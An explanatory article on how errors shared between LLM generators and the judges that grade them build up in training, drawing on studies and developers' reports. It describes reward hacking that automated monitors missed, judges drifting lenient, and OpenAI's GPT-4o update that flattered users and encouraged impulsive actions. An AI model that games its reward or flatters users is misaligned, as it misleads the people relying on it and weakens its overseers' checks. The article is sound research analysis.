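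The developer can also check, without an answer key, how often the judge approves an answer that differs from the one it gives when solving the problem blind, without seeing the generator's answer. In Zhou's main experiment, the ordinary judge approved about 94% of the trained generator's answers. Based on the acceptance rates Zhou reports, a judge that solved the problems blind would have approved only about 20%. So much disagreement between two verdicts from the same model should prompt an investigation. Agreement would be less informative, because both verdicts can rest on the same mistaken solution.

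### Disagreement as a warning

When judges disagree, someone should usually look at the answer. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a software-migration test in which a wrong translation passed its checks and was noticed only because a second model, tried to save money, gave a different result.

The second model doesn't need to write its own answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) has it read the first model's answer and measures how improbable each token is under the second model. On MMLU, this measure ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty. In the selected results for school maths, the figure was lower, at 65% to 70%.

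Agreement is much weaker evidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Kaihua Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to difficult science and maths questions, with 50 attempts per question in each run. On 77% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts, and that answer was wrong 48% of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini repeated the same answer less often but was slightly more accurate. GPT and Claude models also chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, at least among the two smaller sizes compared.

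In a training loop, judges can go from all rejecting a generator's answers to all accepting them. After Zhou's training, judges from three model families all accepted the generator's answers to 255 questions where they had not all done so before. On 117 of those questions, all three had rejected its earlier answer. A developer who looked only for disagreement among the judges would have noticed nothing on those 117 questions, before or after training.

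Peer prediction tries to extract more information from several models' answers than how many of them agree. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, reward an answer for helping a separate model predict what others will answer. The idea is that someone who understands a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while someone who misunderstands it has a harder time guessing what those who understand it will say. Using a predictor with 135 million parameters, they restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost through malicious training.

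Their proof shows that reporting beliefs honestly is a stable strategy if the models share expectations about one another's answers, or if there are enough models with sufficiently varied expectations. This protects against deception more than against shared error, because if nearly all the models sincerely believe the same wrong answer, giving that answer also helps predict the other models' answers.

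### Open-ended answers

Essays and advice have no answer key, so developers usually rely on human ratings, but in MT-Bench, human experts agreed with each other on only about 80% of comparisons. Random mistakes in the ratings can make a judge look less accurate than it is. Suppose half the answers are good, the judge correctly classifies 95% of both good and bad answers, and the raters mislabel one answer in ten at random. The judge's measured false-positive rate will be 14% instead of 5%, because some of the answers the raters call bad are good.

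When the same bad answers fool both the judge and the raters, the measured rate at which the judge accepts bad answers is too low. Suppose the judge accepts 40 of 100 bad answers because they sound confident. If the raters also fall for 30 of those 40, they will label only 70 answers as bad, and the judge accepts 10 of those. The measured rate is about 14%, but the true rate is 40%. If training then produces more answers that fool both, the measured rate can fall while the true rate rises.

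Using a stronger model as the reference instead of human raters causes similar problems. Afrin and Shihab show that random errors in the reference model's scores look exactly like an error shared by all the judges. Comparing the judges with two reference models can distinguish the random errors from the shared one, but only if the reference models' own errors are independent. When Afrin and Shihab compared two reference models from different families, the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school maths and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Neither model could serve as a neutral standard for the open-ended prompts, because answers that one scored higher tended to get lower scores from the other.

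Automated monitors for reward hacking are not yet a dependable substitute for correct answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested them on six controlled training runs, including health advice graded against written criteria. Monitors with fixed instructions flagged no hacking in three of the runs. Giving them access to the training reward did not make them more accurate at locating when hacking began in the other three.

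## How do developers arrange generator and judge in practice?

Developers of large models usually use more than one source of reward. Programs check answers to maths and coding tasks, while people or learned judges assess answers that programs can't check, such as essays and advice. Errors shared by the generator and judge matter most for these answers. Published accounts cover each of the main options described at the start: fresh outside labels, a model that judges itself, and a separate judge that may stay frozen.

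### New human labels in every round

Llama 3 is the clearest case of a judge retrained on fresh outside labels, because Meta collected new human comparisons in each of six rounds. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta built the reward model from the same pretrained model as the generator, so the two probably started with some of the same biases. For some comparisons, annotators also added a third answer by improving the winner, either editing it themselves or giving the model feedback. Meta describes the supervised stage as fine-tuning the pretrained model, which suggests that every round restarted from it. Restarts and labels pooled from all rounds also gave the best results in Wolf and colleagues' experiments.

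Models still produced most of the training data. For each prompt, the latest generator typically wrote 10 to 30 answers, and the reward model picked the best one for supervised fine-tuning. In the early rounds, Meta noticed too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies in the data, and wrote rules to remove or rebalance them. The report doesn't establish whether the reward model had favoured them.

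Meta also asked a version of Llama 3 to rate the training examples, and found that its ratings often disagreed with the reward model's. It kept examples that either judge rated highly, because this found the most good examples in an internal test. But this rule also lets in bad examples that only one judge accepts. If each judge accepts 20% of bad examples and their errors are independent, the rule lets in 36% of them, whereas requiring both judges to accept an example would let in 4%. Whether independent errors help keep out bad data therefore depends on how the developer combines the verdicts.

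For code, Meta found that training its largest model (405 billion parameters) on its own output did not help and could make the model worse. Meta then had the model write about a million coding dialogues and checked the solutions by running them. When a solution failed, the model received the error message and tried again. About 20% of solutions were wrong at first but later corrected. The check was only partly independent, because the model also wrote the tests and could change them after a failure. The same misinterpretation of a problem could therefore appear in both the solution and the tests.

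Earlier versions of Llama 3 also judged some of the coding data for correctness and style, and Meta kept only answers that passed on both. Benchmark scores initially fell because the filter removed too many hard problems. Meta then revised answers to some of the hardest problems until the judge accepted them. This restored hard problems to the data, but revising an answer until a judge accepts it can also produce mistakes that the judge doesn't detect.

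### The generator as its own judge

DeepSeek has moved further towards self-judging. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using the model's own votes as feedback on tasks that are hard to check automatically. DeepSeek based this on constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles, and reported a significant improvement in subjective evaluations.

With *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek stopped using reward models that only output a number. The generator now grades open-ended answers against written criteria, and reinforcement learning trains it in both roles. DeepSeek says that this gives "highly robust scoring" and needs few human annotations, but its description of the judge includes no error measurements.

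The model that became too lenient in Dash and colleagues' experiment also used the same weights to generate and judge. DeepSeek's version may do better because its model is far larger, reasons when it judges, and is rewarded directly for judging well. The human annotations probably anchor the judge, much as the labelled examples did that Dash and colleagues used as one of their safeguards. How well they do so depends on how many there are and whether DeepSeek collects new ones as the generator changes. DeepSeek's description of the judge covers neither point.

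The judge isn't the last influence on the finished model. DeepSeek first trains specialist models for different domains, then trains a single student to match more than ten of them on text that the student writes. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_i),$$

where $\pi$ is the student, $\pi_i$ is specialist $i$ and $w_i$ is that specialist's weight. If the weights sum to one, the best student for a given prompt is

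$$\pi(y) \propto \prod_i \pi_i(y)^{w_i}.$$

Suppose ten equally weighted specialists choose between two answers. If nine give each answer a 50% chance and the tenth gives one of them a 90% chance, the student gives that answer only a 55% chance. If all ten give it a 90% chance, so does the student. Merging therefore dilutes a mistake that only one specialist learned from its judge, but preserves a mistake that they all learned. The dilution may be weaker in practice, because DeepSeek intends the student to learn mainly from the specialist relevant to each task.

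### Self-judging with help from checkable tasks

Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in 2025, also judged its own open-ended answers. Moonshot first used public and in-house preference data to teach the model to judge. During reinforcement learning, the model compared pairs of its answers against several sets of criteria, including some meant to prevent reward hacking and some that people wrote for particular tasks.

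Moonshot kept updating Kimi K2's judge during training, using the generator's latest answers to tasks that a program could check. This arrangement falls between a self-judging model and a judge retrained on fresh outside labels, because the judge gets such labels only for checkable tasks. Moonshot reasoned that better judgement on those tasks would carry over to the rest. That seems plausible for some errors, since a judge that learns to check arithmetic may also check the figures in an essay. It seems less plausible for a bias towards flattery, because maths problems give the judge little chance to learn that it overrates flattering answers.

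The successor, described in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), uses language models as judges for a wider range of work, including coding, web searches and document design. Where a program can check the result, the judge's score supplements that check. Moonshot uses several alternative sets of criteria to make reward hacking harder. This helps if one set has a loophole that another lacks, but if the same model applies them all, its biases can affect every score.

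Kimi K2 was the judge for one type of task, synthetic visual puzzles. The generator, Kimi K2.5, was built on a Kimi K2 checkpoint and had learned from answers that Kimi K2 wrote. Li and colleagues found that judges can favour models trained on text the judges wrote. The effect may be smaller for puzzles, because grading a task with a correct answer depends less on the judge's taste.

Kimi K2.5's training penalizes the model for changing too much from the version that wrote the current batch of answers, so the penalty doesn't directly limit how far the model moves from its starting point in total. Moonshot may have changed these arrangements for its newer model with 2.8 trillion parameters, described in *Kimi K3* (2026).

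### Separate judges and mixed rewards

Other developers combine different kinds of judge. *GLM-5* (2026) describes using fixed rules, reward models that score outcomes, and language models that act as judges. It describes the reward models as efficient but especially easy to exploit, and the rules as precise but limited to what a program can express. A rule and a language model are likely to make different mistakes, so combining them should help where both apply. But rules can't fully capture qualities such as tact, so the learned judges have to assess those alone. GLM-5 also learned from answers written by people, which add text from outside the loop.

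*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses a judge, a language model trained on curated preference pairs, to compare each open-ended answer with a fixed reference. The generator's reward depends on how likely its answer is to beat the reference. The judge is frozen if it stays the same throughout the generator's training.

Comparing every answer with a fixed reference also limits how much the generator can gain from exploiting the judge. An answer that already has a 98% chance of winning can gain at most two percentage points by adding more of whatever the judge scores highly. But this limit has little effect early in training, when most answers are still close to the reference. The developers also added a length penalty, which they say kept answers from growing too long.

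For science and maths, the Step developers replaced a simple answer-matching program with a model-based checker. Over 450 training steps, this improved results by an average of 2.0%. A model can recognise equivalent answers that the program would reject, as with the square roots in Xin's study. It may also accept wrong answers that the program would have caught, so a gain in one run doesn't show which checker is safer over a longer one.

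### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the episode in unusual detail.

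OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The model's memory of earlier conversations may also have worsened sycophancy in some cases.

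Changing the weights given to different signals can reverse the direction of training even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 points below a frank one, while user ratings score it 0.5 points above. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the flattering answer scores 0.22 points lower overall. With 60% of the weight, it scores 0.02 points higher, so training starts to favour flattery. These numbers are illustrative because OpenAI did not publish its weights.

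OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem for several reasons:

- Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on release measured sycophancy.
- In trials with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. These trials also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they could share the bias of the new reward signal.
- Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user trials, and later called this the wrong decision.

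OpenAI first changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, then restored the previous version of the model. It added sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to consider blocking releases over problems with personality or honesty, and planned an optional early testing phase for users. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

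This case involved user feedback, so it shows what happens when training optimises a biased signal. It isn't evidence of a generator and judge drifting together, because the account describes no repeated cycle in which users' ratings changed in response to the model.

### A habit that entered the training data

OpenAI's models developed a habit of using the word "goblin", which OpenAI traced to its reward for a "Nerdy" personality. This case is closer to a training loop because the models' own answers later became training data. After the release of GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%.

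OpenAI found some direct evidence that reused answers passed the habit on. Its fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 also mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality. But OpenAI removed the reward too late for GPT-5.5, so the reward may also have contributed to the increase. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separates the two causes.

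The account also doesn't show that the judge changed. A fixed reward with a slight preference for creature words could have started the habit, and the reused answers could then have passed it on. A bias can grow this way across generations of models even if the judge doesn't learn from the generator.

OpenAI checked for these words early on because users had complained about the model's overfamiliar tone and a safety researcher had happened to notice a few mentions of goblins. Unusual words are easy to count once someone suspects them. A growing tendency to sound too certain or leave out inconvenient details would be much harder to detect by counting words.

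### What developers leave unpublished

The descriptions of the judges in the Llama 3, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4 reports don't include the correlation between generator and judge errors, either at the start of training or by round, or the judge's false-positive rate on the generator's current answers. Meta's remark that its two quality scores often disagreed comes closest, but it compares two judges, and Meta gives no figure and doesn't say which judge was right.

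A judge's accuracy on a standard test does not reliably show how useful it will be for training a generator. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used judges with 4 billion parameters to train generators of the same size, and rated the generators on an Elo scale. With judges that reasoned before answering, the generator trained against a specially trained judge peaked at 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, when the generator trained against an off-the-shelf judge was at 542. With judges that answered immediately, the generator trained against the specially trained judge stayed ahead throughout, with a peak of 961 against 476. In a separate comparison of versions of one judge, the version most accurate on a fixed test was not necessarily the best one to train against.

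Most of the evidence about shared errors during training comes from experiments on small models. These experiments are good at showing that a mechanism exists. For example, when generator and judge share weights, an update to one can change the other, whatever the models' size. Two observations from large models also fit the small experiments. Meta's largest model gained nothing from training on its own unchecked output, and a habit rewarded in an OpenAI model spread beyond the setting where it began.

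The size of the effect is much harder to predict for current models. Most of the training experiments that compared a judge's verdicts with an answer key used models with at most 14 billion parameters, while the larger version of DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion. A stronger generator makes fewer mistakes, so the judge has fewer to approve wrongly. But stronger models also tend to make more similar mistakes, and judges catch a smaller share of a strong generator's errors. Small experiments can't show which effect is larger at the scale of current models, especially when developers also use human labels, automatic checks and several judges at once.

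Developers could measure much of this with data they already produce. For example, Kimi K2 wrote answers to checkable tasks throughout its training. Before each update to the judge, its developers could record which of the wrong answers the judge would have approved, and so track its false-positive rate over time. They would still need human ratings for essays and advice.
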